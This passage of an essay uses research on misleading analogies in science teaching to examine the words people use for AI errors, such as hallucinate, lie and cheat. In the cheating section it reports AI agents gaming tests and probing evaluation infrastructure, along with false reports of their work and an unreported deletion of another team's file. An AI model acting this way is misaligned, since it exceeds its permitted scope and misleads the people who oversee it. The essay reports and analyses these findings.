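The likely reason is that the students did not understand reservoirs. The reservoir group answered only 35% of questions about water flow correctly. In later interviews, even college-educated people described water as leaving its source strongly and weakening along the pipe, with a sharp drop at any narrow point. They described electric current the same way, because they applied the analogy correctly but carried over their mistakes about water.

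This matters for human metaphors because people can also be wrong about humans. Someone who hears that a chatbot lied will apply whatever they believe about liars. If they believe liars hesitate, they may take a fluent answer as a sign of honesty.

One person in the interviews also switched analogies halfway through. Thinking of water, this person decided that two parallel resistors act like "one big pipe of some obscure description" and would reduce the current. The experimenter then suggested thinking of a crowd, and the person soon worked out that two gates let twice as many people through. The experimenter may have hinted that the first answer was wrong by suggesting a crowd, but did not give the right one.

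### Medical students and the plumbing of the heart

An analogy that gives beginners a first grasp of a subject can later keep them from understanding it fully. Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) found this when they explored medical students' knowledge in open-ended discussions. Their paper, *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, traces common errors to eight ways a single analogy can mislead.

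Many students learn about blood vessels by comparison with household plumbing. In rigid pipes under steady pressure, the only important obstacle to flow is resistance, which depends mainly on the pipe's width. But blood vessels stretch, and the heart accelerates the blood with every beat, so the vessels' stretchiness and the blood's inertia also oppose the flow. Students usually hear about all three, but they have often ignored stretchiness and inertia or treated them as forms of resistance. They thought stretchiness mattered because a stretched vessel is wider, and they confused the density of blood with its viscosity.

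These students rejected the plumbing analogy's most obvious false implication, that blood vessels are rigid, but still accepted others that depend on it. Similarly, a user may reject the idea that a chatbot has a guilty conscience but still expect it to lie only when it has something to gain.

Other students wrongly applied a property of skeletal muscle to the heart. A single skeletal muscle fibre pulls harder as it gets longer, up to a point, and then pulls more weakly. The heart also pumps more blood the fuller it is, but in a living body its output levels off and never falls with further filling. Students thought that it did fall, as did some physicians, and the same mistake appeared in some textbooks. The students concluded that a heart fails because it has stretched too far. In fact the heart weakens because the mechanisms that activate its muscle break down, and it enlarges in response.

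Spiro and colleagues explain why nobody questioned this. The two graphs look alike, both concern muscle, and a failing heart really is enlarged. Students also compared the heart to an overstretched balloon, which describes its size well but does not explain why it fails. Each similarity made the others more convincing. In the same way, a chatbot's false answer can look like a lie if it is fluent, happens to suit the company that made the chatbot, and comes with an apology, though none of these shows that the model intended to deceive.

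Single words misled students as well. Some took "compliance", the established medical term for the stretchiness of a blood vessel, to mean that vessels give way under the onslaught of blood or obey orders from the nervous system. Teachers who spoke of blood "pooling" in the veins led students to imagine stagnant reservoirs outside the main circulation. These students were well past the introductory stage, so their errors are a reason to doubt that "hallucinate" loses its ordinary associations as soon as it becomes a technical term.

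Spiro and colleagues do not report how many students made each mistake, and they had no comparison group that learned without the analogies. Students might have made some of the errors anyway, because blood flow is hard to understand. Still, the errors match the analogies closely enough to make it plausible that the analogies caused them, particularly where students converted every new factor into resistance.

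### Atoms that want electrons

Chemistry students often explain what atoms do by saying what the atoms want. *The secret life of the chemical bond* (Taber and Watts, 1996) quotes students who said that fluorine is "being greedy" and that two electric charges "don't like each other". The paper's longest example is a conversation between Taber, who taught chemistry at an English college, and a first-year student he and Watts call Jas.

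Jas, a chemistry student, said that a sodium atom wants to form compounds but is happy on its own. She said that if a chlorine atom came near, the sodium atom would realise it could become more stable by giving up an electron. She agreed when Taber asked whether the atom enjoys forming compounds and gets its kicks that way. After they talked about single-celled animals, she decided that an atom doesn't think and that bonding just happens. Minutes later she said that a sodium atom left without a partner was probably jealous, and then that atoms have no feelings at all. The following week she easily passed her end-of-year chemistry test.

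She may have been going along with her teacher, who suggested the kicks and the jealousy, but "happy" and "realise" were her own words.

Taber and Watts distinguish weak from strong anthropomorphism. In the weak kind, the speaker knows that atoms have no wishes and uses "wants" as a metaphor. In the strong kind, the wish is the explanation, as when someone says that sodium reacts with chlorine because it wants to. Taber and Watts worry that the strong kind seems complete, so a student who is satisfied with it has no reason to ask about energy or electric fields.

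Many students don't look past the octet rule they learn at school, which holds that atoms in common substances usually have eight electrons in their outer shell. The rule helps predict which simple compounds exist, but it doesn't explain why they form. *College students' conceptions of chemical stability* (Taber, 2009) reports a survey in which 274 of 330 students from 17 British institutions agreed that a sodium atom would become stable if it either lost one electron or gained seven. Both changes leave eight electrons in the outer shell. Losing one electron produces the sodium ion found in table salt, but gaining seven would produce an extremely unstable ion with seven negative charges. The students were unlikely to have met any ion with more than three.

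Taber then asked students to compare the particles directly, in case they had misread the question. In two groups at one college, 21 of 29 students judged the ion with seven extra electrons more stable than the neutral atom, as did 17 of 19 at another college. Most gave the full outer shell as their reason, and one wrote that an atom with eight outer electrons "will stay that way forever". This is wrong, because every atom in methane has a full outer shell and methane still burns.

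The survey measured how students used the octet rule, not whether they thought atoms have wishes. A student could misapply the rule without ever using the word "want", so the results do not prove that human language caused the error. They do show how firmly students can hold a goal-like explanation that gives the right answer for most of the substances they meet. Users could hold on to "The chatbot wanted to please me" for just as long, because it would be right often enough to convince them, but it would not prepare them for errors that don't please anyone.

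### Purposes in evolution and feelings in picture books

Students of biology make a related mistake when they say that a species changed because it needed to. Natural selection has no such purpose; animals that happen to have a useful trait leave more offspring, so the trait becomes more common. Kelemen and colleagues (2014, *Psychological Science*) note that students improve only modestly even after extended teaching. They trace the difficulty to habits of thought that appear in early childhood and are useful in everyday life.

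People habitually explain things by intention. This works well for a dam, which exists because beavers built it. When people explain a whole species this way, they suppose that the animals' own intentions drive their evolution. Legare, Lane and Evans (2013) discuss this mistake in *Anthropomorphizing Science*. Children in the first years of school can still learn the basics of natural selection from a storybook, and it is unclear whether belief in purposes hinders them more than other misunderstandings do.

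Storybooks can also encourage children to explain animals in human terms. *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information* reports that Marriott examined 1,064 modern picture books and concluded that they typically give a misleading impression of animals, partly by portraying them as human. The review adds that children may struggle to recognise human details like crying when sad or sleeping with a blanket as fantasy, because they do these things themselves.

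Ganea, Canfield and colleagues (2014), in *Do cavies talk?*, tested the effect of the words alone. They made picture books about three animals that few children know, which were cavies (South American rodents), oxpeckers (birds) and handfish. Both versions of each book had realistic drawings and the same facts. One version used only factual language, while the other included human behavior. For example, a mother cavy tucked her babies into bed and told them not to be afraid. Seventy children aged three to five heard one of the two versions. After each book, a second experimenter showed the child a photograph of the real animal, said she knew nothing about it, and asked for help with six yes-or-no questions.

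Children in both groups answered about 90% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 54% of questions about things the books had not covered, and the choice of words made no reliable difference. The wording did affect whether they believed that the real animals talk, feel proud or have friends. Children who had heard the factual text said no 53% of the time, compared with 37% for those who had heard the human version. The gap was widest among the five-year-olds, at 63% against 40%.

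Some questions had clearer answers than others. Cavies don't talk, but whether oxpeckers have friends depends on what counts as a friend. The wording of the books changed the children's answers about behaviour and emotions, but not about friendship and similar matters. Ganea and colleagues also point out two possible explanations for the difference. The human-like text may have encouraged children to see animals as people, or the factual text may have discouraged a tendency they already had. In a second study they added human-like pictures, such as a bird wearing clothes and reading. They conclude from the two studies that human-like storybooks can also make it harder for younger children to learn facts.

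The first study suggests that a news report about AI could both inform and mislead a reader. The reader may correctly learn that a chatbot invented a legal case, but also infer from the word "lied" that it knew the case was false. A test of what the reader remembered would reveal the correct fact but miss the mistaken inference.

### Using the words without believing them

Teachers once discouraged describing nature in human terms, and many scientists still frown on it in formal writing. Manneh, Hamza and colleagues (2018) observe in *The role of anthropomorphisms in students' reasoning about chemical structure and bonding* that such language is common at all levels of education, and even among experts. An older view, derived from the psychologist Jean Piaget, held that children grow out of it. According to Manneh and colleagues, researchers have largely moved from arguing over whether to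 ban it to asking how it might help students understand.

Pinchas Tamir and Anat Zohar, and later Zohar and Shlomit Ginossar, found that biology students can describe nature in human terms without believing the descriptions literally, and argued against banning such language. Taber and Watts give further reasons for tolerance. Charles Darwin wrote about natural selection in human terms and thought that "everyone knows what is meant". The education researcher Jay Lemke observed school science lessons and estimated that 20 to 25% of a class was engaged when the teacher spoke in a formal scientific style, compared with 80 or 90% when the teacher spoke of atoms and electrons as if they were people. When one teacher said that electrons "like to" have opposite spins, a student called out "They like to?", plainly aware that the phrase was a figure of speech.

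Since a teacher can't judge a student's beliefs by a verb such as "belong", a better test is to ask the student to explain without it. Two of the students whom Taber interviewed said that certain electrons in a chemical bond "belong" to the chlorine atom. When asked whether atoms really own electrons, one replaced the word at once, saying that the electrons "originated from" chlorine and that the two atoms now shared them. The other did not understand the question, and eventually conceded that nobody could tell a chlorine electron from a carbon one. A third student said that iodine molecules want to join together, but her correct account of how shifting electrons create a weak attraction between them would have worked without that phrase.

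The same question would be useful with AI. If someone who says a chatbot lied can restate this as "it gave a false date because its training rewarded answering", the verb does little harm. If they can say only that the chatbot was dishonest, the metaphor is their whole explanation. Jas may have been in that position with sodium. Taber and Watts suggest that she perhaps knew atoms have no wishes but had no other explanation.

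But this defence does not always work. The medical students did not take the plumbing analogy literally, and it still misled them about how blood flows. Adults who insist that a chatbot is only a machine may likewise keep predicting its mistakes as if it were a person, because they know nothing about machines on which to base a different prediction.

### How teachers repair an analogy

The simplest way to fix a misleading analogy is to explain where it stops working. Gray and Holyoak's *Teaching by Analogy* (2021), which builds on earlier guides by David Treagust and others, uses the example of a cell as a restaurant kitchen. The cooks stand for ribosomes, the parts of the cell that make proteins, and the dishes stand for the proteins. The analogy fails for cell division, because a kitchen does not split into two kitchens. Gray and Holyoak advise teachers to describe the familiar case in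 full, explain which parts correspond, and then say which parts have no counterpart.

One study they describe supports teaching students how the parts of an analogy correspond. High-school students learned about the cell by comparing it to a factory, using a picture, a study guide and direct instruction on which parts matched. They did better on a later test than students who had no picture, students who had only the study guide, and students who had only read a textbook chapter. The experiment tested the whole lesson, so it does not show how much stating the analogy's limits helps.

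Spiro and colleagues recommend warning students about an analogy's flaws, but are pessimistic about relying on such warnings. They report that over time students tend to remember the analogy and forget the warning, even when teachers and textbooks have been explicit. They give no figures, but this is still a bad sign for articles that say a chatbot "lied" and add in brackets that it has no intentions.

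A refutation text is more forceful than a warning. It states a common error, says it is wrong, and explains what is true. For Taber's students, it might begin, "You may think a sodium atom would be stable with seven extra electrons because its outer shell would be full. But the atom would not be stable, because its nucleus cannot hold so much extra negative charge." This gives students a cause to replace the full shell. A warning that atoms don't really want anything doesn't explain why sodium reacts.

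Some errors persist because the correct analogy seems absurd to the student. Brown and Clement (1989), in *Overcoming misconceptions via analogical reasoning*, studied tutors who addressed this with a chain of comparisons. A student who denies that a table pushes up on a book will readily agree that a compressed spring pushes up on a hand, but may not see how a rigid table is like a spring. A book resting on a thin, bendy board is a bridging analogy, close enough to both cases for the student to accept each step. Two of the four tutoring interviews they examined produced a noticeable change of mind. They concluded that the student needs a sound belief to start from, that the tutor may have to build the connection explicitly, and that discussion may work where a text or lecture doesn't. Often the student also needs a new explanation of the original case (here, that the table bends very slightly).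 These conclusions are tentative because they rest on only four interviews.

An analogy may also correct a misconception that evidence alone has not. Students commonly believe that a light bulb uses up electric current. TIE, a publication for teachers at international schools, recounts a 1989 study by Dupin and Johsua in which many students kept this belief even after seeing that the current was the same on both sides of the bulb. The researchers then compared the circuit to a train running round a circular track. If the train fills the whole loop, its carriages must pass every point at the same rate, even if one stretch is hard to get through. This gives students a reason why the current is the same on both sides of the bulb.

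### Several analogies at once

Spiro and colleagues proposed to correct one analogy with another. Their example is a muscle fibre, which contracts when thousands of tiny arms inside it attach to neighbouring strands and pull them toward the centre. Many medical students thought of these arms as a rowing crew. Each new analogy in the series corrects or completes an earlier one:

| Analogy | What it gets right | What remains to correct or add |
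|---|---|---|
| A rowing crew | Many small arms pull like oars | The pull is toward the centre of the fibre |
| Two crews rowing toward each other | The pull is toward the centre | Oars slip through water, but the arms attach to something |
| A turnbuckle (a threaded sleeve that draws two rods together) | Attached parts move together, and only so far | A fibre can also stretch only so far |
| A woven finger trap | There is a limit to stretching | Only some of the arms pull at any moment |
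| A galley whose caller picks out certain rowers | Some arms pull while others wait | Where the arms get their energy |

Students keep using the old analogies. They learn to superimpose the images and focus on the one that suits the question, thinking of the finger trap when a muscle is long and the turnbuckle when it is short. Spiro and colleagues had not completed formal tests of the method and say only that informal use was encouraging. Students would also need to remember five analogies and when to use each.

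A similar but shorter series of analogies could explain why a chatbot gives a false birthday. A student guessing in an exam shows why answering can score better than leaving a blank, but people may assume that the guesser will give the same answer if asked again. Drawing dates from a hat shows why the model produced three different ones, but wrongly suggests that every date is equally likely. A third comparison might be a loaded die, which lands on some numbers far more often than others. None of these comparisons involves lying, and each corrects a specific wrong prediction.

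Gray and Holyoak also advise teachers to show both halves of a comparison at once, line up or colour the matching parts, and point to them, because comparing takes up attention that beginners need for the subject itself. They recommend that teachers connect mathematical operations to what these mean in the situation, and let students draw further conclusions for themselves once they know the material fairly well.

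Analogies help students most when they already know a lot about the familiar thing used for comparison, and some research suggests that analogies can harm weaker students. Yet people with poor spatial skills understood the El Niño weather system better after reading a comparison with air escaping from a balloon.

Students may also fail to use an analogy they have just learned. Gray and Holyoak describe an experiment in which college students had to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also damage healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of students found this unaided. Among students who had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down separate roads, roughly 40% found it without a hint, and another 30% found it after a hint that the story might help. A user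 who has read a good explanation of how chatbots work may likewise need a reminder when reading an answer.

### What carries over to AI

Science teachers want students to understand, but a student who correctly works out the current in a circuit doesn't have to decide whether to rely on the answer. None of the studies here recorded whether a better analogy led anyone to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Someone could use the exam guesser and loaded die analogies perfectly and still copy a false date from a chatbot.

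Chatbots, unlike atoms, can also describe themselves in human terms. When a teacher tells a class that sodium doesn't really want anything, the sodium can't contradict her, but a chatbot may write "I'm sorry, I panicked" every day, long after the user has read a careful article about language models. The talking cavy in Ganea and colleagues' study is a closer comparison, but the children then saw a photograph of a silent animal, and chatbot users have no equivalent.

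Chemistry teachers have a simpler job in another respect, because atoms have no wishes and teachers can reject the whole idea that they do. A language model has internal signals that partly distinguish questions it can answer from questions it can't, and its training rewards some kinds of answer over others. A good correction of "it lied" therefore has to separate the false part of the phrase from the part that has some basis.

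Gentner and Gentner's method transfers more easily than any particular result. They looked for a pattern of right and wrong answers that only one picture of electricity would produce, and that an average score would have hidden. Researchers could tell one group that a chatbot guesses like a student in an exam and another that it lies like a dishonest salesman, then ask both which of a hundred questions it will get wrong. The first group should pick questions about obscure facts, and the second should pick questions where a false answer would benefit the company. Researchers could then check the predictions against the chatbot's actual answers to see which group did better, and count how many wrong answers each group accepted.

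## What do words like hallucinate, lie and cheat get right and wrong?

When a chatbot gives a false date, people may say that it hallucinated, confabulated, bullshitted, lied or guessed. When an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer, for example by editing files and running programs) finishes a task by breaking the task's rules, they say that it cheated. Each word brings to mind a different human situation, which leads people to infer different things about the model. Some of these inferences are true of language models, and a few help to predict the next error.

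### Hallucinate and confabulate

A person who hallucinates perceives something that isn't there. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, quote a definition from research on the mind: "percepts without corresponding external stimuli". The word fits language models in one respect, because a model can produce a statement with no fact behind it, much as the person has an experience with no object behind it. The match is closest when someone asks a model to summarise a document and the summary contains a claim that the document doesn't. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI defined the word in roughly this way, as content "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the term may give people wrong ideas about how the model learns, but kept using it in the report.

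The word "hallucinate" gives the wrong idea of what causes a model's errors. People usually hallucinate because of something out of the ordinary, such as schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease or a recent bereavement, and otherwise see what is there. A model generates false statements in the same way as true ones. A user who thinks of hallucination as a temporary episode will watch for signs that the chatbot is in a bad state, such as rambling or absurd claims, and may accept a false date because the rest of the reply is sensible.

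The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry object to "hallucinate" on broader grounds. They say a metaphor fails if what it draws on is too unlike what it describes, if there is no workable mapping between the two, or if what it draws on is itself unclear. "Snakes are just big worms" fails in the first way because worms don't kill people, and "Life is hell" fails in the third because most people understand life better than hell. Pantsar and Fabry argue that "hallucinate" fails in all three ways. Only something with conscious experiences can hallucinate, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. Hallucination is a kind of perception, whereas producing language is a kind of action. And researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination.

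The first of these arguments would also rule out useful metaphors. A star is nothing like an atomic nucleus, yet comparing the atom to the solar system taught generations of students something about it, because some of the relations match. The second argument is better, since it identifies a relation that people may wrongly carry over. Errors of perception occur in taking in information, so the word suggests that the model has misread something, when often there was nothing to read. The third matters less to a newspaper reader, who knows only that hallucinating people see things that aren't there. Pantsar and Fabry anticipate this objection and reply that ordinary people also differ in what they mean by words like "pain" and "lying". They are probably right that people differ about hallucination too, but they offer no evidence of what readers infer when they hear that a chatbot hallucinated.

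Some writers prefer "confabulate". The journalist Benj Edwards recommended it in 2023 because a person who confabulates fills a gap in memory without meaning to deceive anyone. The word fits the false birthday because a plausible detail took the place of a missing one and nothing suggests a wish to deceive. Pantsar and Fabry reply that confabulation in this sense concerns memories of one's own life, which chatbots don't have.

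A different mismatch matters more for users. People who confabulate believe their stories and may stick to them when challenged, whereas chatbots tend to agree with the user. Someone who challenges a chatbot's answer and sees it change may therefore mistake the new answer for a recovered memory, when the chatbot has only agreed with them.

### Bullshit

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater rejected both "hallucinate" and "lie" and argued that ChatGPT produces bullshit. They took the term from Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished the bullshitter from the liar. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter, such as a student trying to sound well read, doesn't care whether what he says is true.

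Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. In soft bullshit, the speaker has no concern for truth but isn't trying to mislead anyone about his purposes. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about those purposes. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. Either it has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to tell the truth, or its intentions come from its design, which aims at convincing text. In both cases, it is indifferent to truth. More tentatively, they suggest that ChatGPT may also produce hard bullshit, because its function is to seem like someone with beliefs and purposes, and it can be useful to describe a system with such a function as if it had intentions.

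Pantsar and Fabry reject both claims. They say that even soft bullshit needs a speaker with an agenda, and that ChatGPT has none. On hard bullshit, they argue that describing a system as if it had an intention doesn't give it one. If the intention belongs to the developers, the topic is now OpenAI's motives rather than the chatbot's errors, and Pantsar and Fabry know of no evidence that OpenAI set out to deceive people about what ChatGPT is for.

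The case against calling a language model's output hard bullshit is sound. The case against calling it soft bullshit is weaker, because soft bullshit involves no intention to mislead people about an agenda, and a program with no agenda plainly has no such intention. But by the argument from the two possibilities, every language model produces soft bullshit, whatever its error rate, so the label can't help a user choose between two chatbots or two answers from the same one.

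"Bullshit" gets something important right. Hicks and colleagues stress that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its answer is true, because the same process produces its true and false answers. A user who understands this won't take ten correct answers as a sign that the chatbot checks its facts.

The idea that a model is indifferent to truth causes trouble because it can mean two things. One is that the model doesn't care about truth, and there is no reason to think it does. The other is that its output and internal states have nothing to do with truth, which is false. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews attempts to use measures of a model's confidence to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In realistic tests of factual knowledge, these measures usually score about 70 to 85%, where the score is how often a randomly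 picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. A user who believed that chatbots were indifferent in the second sense would discount every answer equally, and so reject many right ones.

Hicks and colleagues may have made a similar mistake. They wrote that connecting a model to a database doesn't work, because the model uses the results only to make its text more convincing. The large gains from retrieval on the FreshQA test are evidence against that claim.

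### Lie

Calling a false answer a lie implies, as the comparison with a lying witness did, that the model knew the truth and wanted to deceive. Nothing in the case of Kalai's birthday supports either claim. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts and showed no sign of knowing the correct one and hiding it.

Yona and colleagues cite a more direct test, in which researchers trained models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules. The training worked for those violations but not for false statements of fact. If the false statements were lies, a model that had learned to confess should have confessed to them too. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model can't report an error that it doesn't represent internally.

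"Lie" fits better when the model has the correct information. If an agent's test log shows two failures and the agent reports that every test passed, a gap in its knowledge doesn't explain the false report. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious during tests in which they had broken the rules. The models did not reliably admit it. Even when they described what they had done, they often called it allowed, and AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. A false report is a good reason to read the log, but it doesn't establish that the model intended to deceive.

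Someone who believes a chatbot lied about a person's birthday will assume it knows the correct date and may demand the truth. The chatbot will then give another date, which the user may take as an admission of the truth.

### Guess

"Guess" is arguably the most useful of the six words. Kalai and colleagues compare a model to a student who guesses in an exam, and the comparison matches how developers score their models.

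The comparison also predicts what a change in the scoring would do, which "hallucinate" and "bullshit" do not. Students leave more blanks when wrong answers lose marks. If a right answer still earns one point but a wrong one loses *k*, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns on average

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). A penalty of one point gives the 50% threshold mentioned earlier, while three points raise it to 75% and nine points to 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the penalty in their instructions. The prediction holds if developers keep whichever version scores best, whether or not the model wants marks.

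Results from existing models fit this reasoning. Yona and colleagues compared leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge. Most of them rarely declined to answer and made many errors, while the models whose answers were most reliable declined much more often.

The comparison is less accurate about which questions a model would leave blank. A student who knows exactly which answers are guesses can leave out only those. Models are worse at telling which of their answers are guesses, so they would withhold right answers too. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that got 75 of every 100 answers right and whose confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 71% of the time. To cut its errors from 25% to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers, or 39 of the 75. If its confidence ranked the right answer higher 85% of the time, it would still have to withhold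 about 28% of them. Developers who want to keep those right answers have a reason to tolerate guesses, even if they change the scoring.

The word "guess" suggests a check that users can do themselves. Someone who is guessing may well give a different answer next time, so a user can ask the question again in a new conversation. Researchers have automated this by sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings differ. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, this measure ranked right answers above wrong ones 79% of the time on average. A user who had asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times would have seen its answers differ.

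The check fails when the model is consistently wrong. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and distinguish them from answers the model is unsure of. "Guess" also suggests that the speaker knows they are guessing and will sound hesitant, but current models are poor at expressing their uncertainty in words, so a user who relies on tone will accept a guess that sounds confident.

### Cheat

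AISI defines cheating as reaching a task's goal through an unintended shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. It applies the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent". In its tests, agents had to hack a simulated computer system, within set limits, to find a hidden sequence of characters. Some searched the internet for the solution, attacked systems that weren't part of the task, or probed the testing software for the answer. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. In one test that was impossible to solve because of a set-up mistake, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure.

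The comparison with a human cheat usefully implies that a good score doesn't prove anyone did the work. A user who asks an agent to make a program pass its tests should check that the agent fixed the program and didn't rewrite the tests.

It is less clear that the agent knows it is doing wrong. AISI found cases where a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. But models often didn't address this question in their reasoning. When researchers asked them afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong in less than half of cases.

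Catching one AI agent cheating may not discourage others, although people expect it to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When the record labelled the cheat as rejected, most agents still copied it, and in a test where an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. A manager who shows agents another agent's cheat as a warning may therefore only teach them how to do it.

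The word "cheat" also invites an inference about character. Someone who cheats at cards might also cheat on their taxes, and Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the same reasoning about AI. Vaid's results give it some support. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Cheating did carry over to new tasks, but how much it did so depended on what the agents had just seen, which a fixed trait would not explain. AISI adds that more capable models cheated neither more nor less than weaker ones, and attributes the differences between models largely to how developers had trained them.

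| Word | What the human does | What is true of language models | What is often false | What a user who believed it might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinate | Perceives something that isn't there | The statement has no fact or source behind it | The system perceives things, and errors come in episodes | Trust a false date because the rest of the reply is sensible |
| Confabulate | Fills a gap in memory and believes the result | A plausible detail replaces a missing one, with no sign of deceit | The system has memories of its own life and will stand by its story | Take a changed answer for a recovered memory |
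| Bullshit | Speaks without caring what is true | One process produces both true and false statements | Answers and internal signals are unrelated to truth | Discount every answer equally |
| Lie | Says something they believe false in order to deceive | An agent's log sometimes contradicts its report | The system knows the right answer and has a motive to hide it | Demand the truth and accept the next answer |
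| Guess | Answers without knowing, because a blank earns nothing | Scoring rewards answers, and doubtful answers often vary | The system notices when it is guessing and will sound unsure | Trust a confident tone |
| Cheat | Knowingly breaks the rules to gain an advantage | A high score can hide work that nobody did | The system always knows it is doing wrong, and rejection deters it | Reject one cheat and stop checking |

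### What the published rates measure

Testers can keep a word like "lie" and define it exactly. This makes results comparable, but readers who know only the ordinary meaning may misunderstand the figures.

In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates for leading models that ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly among those it did not get right, so it doesn't show what share of all its answers are false. Suppose a model with a rate of 59% gets 60 of 100 questions right. It answers about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and leaves the rest unanswered, so 24 of its 84 answers are false, or 29%. If a weaker model with the same rate gets only 30 right, it gives about 41 wrong answers out of 71, or 58%. To know how often a model's answers are false, a user needs its accuracy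 as well as its hallucination rate.

Yona and colleagues propose another definition, which counts only confident errors as hallucinations. Under this definition, a chatbot that gives the wrong birthday but makes clear that it is unsure has not hallucinated, because the user has some warning. A developer could then lower a model's hallucination rate by training it to express doubt, without making it any more knowledgeable. This would help users only if the model expressed doubt mainly about answers that were likely to be wrong.

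Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, this average ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agent with an average of 60% might cheat in 60% of its runs in every scenario, or it might always cheat in 15 scenarios and never in the other ten. The second kind of agent would be much easier to work with if the user knew which scenarios it cheated in.

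The same percentage can also cover very different kinds of harm. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that Gray Swan counts tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary as cheating. In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. That may do more damage than rigging a score on a practice test, though each adds one to the count. The ordinary word "cheat" also fits the deletion poorly, and "careless" might be closer.

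GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest hallucination rate quoted here and the lowest cheating rate. The hallucination test measures whether a model declines to answer questions it can't get right, while the cheating test measures whether an agent respects the limits of a task. Astra's results are therefore less surprising than they would be if both words described a single trait of dishonesty. One model can't show how the two rates are related in general, but a user who picked Astra because it rarely cheats, and then stopped checking its facts, would have made a mistake that the vocabulary encourages.

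### Metaphors without a person in them

One response is to compare AI with something that has no mind, using engineers' words such as "bug" and "glitch". But Pantsar and Fabry point out that a bug means software isn't running as its programmers intended. A chatbot that gives a false date usually is running as intended, since its design makes some factual errors unavoidable. A user who hears the error called a "glitch" may wait for a fix and then trust the next date the chatbot gives.

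Lin examines six misconceptions about language models, several of which come from comparisons with machines or animals: that models are just autocomplete or "stochastic parrots"; that they are the average of the internet; that they only memorise their training data; that they remember everything about a user, or nothing; that training on human feedback adds a removable filter to a neutral core; and that they think like humans, or understand nothing. Lin finds some truth in each and traces the errors to how people use that truth. "Stochastic parrots", for example, began as shorthand for a broad critique of very large models, including the sources of their training data. People later used it as a complete account of how the models work.

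These comparisons avoid false ideas about motives, but several would mislead a user about where errors come from. A parrot repeats what it has heard, so someone who thinks of a chatbot as a parrot will assume that a false date came from some website, and may blame the website. But a model can produce false birthdays even if every birthday in its training text is correct.

An average gives the same result each time you calculate it, so "the average of the internet" doesn't explain why one question produced three dates. Lin traces the misconception that a model outputs an average to confusing the distribution it has learned with a single sample from it. People who hold this misconception tend to think bland writing is mathematically inevitable, but a developer or user can change the style through the prompt or sampling settings.

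The idea that models only memorise may do the most harm, because it makes precise details look reliable. Models do reproduce some passages word for word, but a user who thinks they do nothing else will assume that an exact quotation or a full legal citation came from a real source. These are among the details that most need checking.

Mistaken ideas about memory affect what people expect after they correct an error. A user who corrects a chatbot about a birthday on Monday may expect it to know the right date on Tuesday. According to Lin, conversations don't change a model's weights, though a product may save notes separately and add them to later conversations. Whether the correction lasts therefore depends on the product.

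### Plainer words

Pantsar and Fabry doubt that anyone needs a mental metaphor when plain terms such as "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong" are available. They suspect that companies like "hallucination" partly because it disguises a weakness in their products.

"Hallucinate" and "lie" usually add very little to "wrong", which only means that an error happened. From "guess", users can also infer that they should ask again, be careful with rare facts, and expect the model to leave more questions unanswered if the scoring changes. A plain description can give the same advice, but it has to include more than the word "wrong".

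Several researchers have suggested alternatives to these words. Lin recommends describing what a system can do in functional terms, and specifying the tools and settings involved. One academic publisher warns in its policy that a model's knowledge may be incomplete because its training data stops at a certain year. Lin objects that this depends on the product, since some systems look up current information, and proposes asking whether the system in question does so and how anyone checks its main claims. Freire and colleagues suggest "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, so that people can acknowledge the independence without implying human motives. NIST, the US government's standards institute, uses "solution contamination" for one kind of cheating, in which an agent solves a test with information it wasn't supposed to have. This term is more exact than "cheating"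 and leaves open what the agent knew, but it is harder to understand, so a newspaper would do better with "it found the answer online".

The same approach works for a notice to customers. Here is an invented one from a railway company whose chatbot gave out the wrong refund deadline:

> On Tuesday our virtual assistant got confused and hallucinated a refund policy. It has learned from its mistake, and you can rely on it again.

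A plainer version might read:

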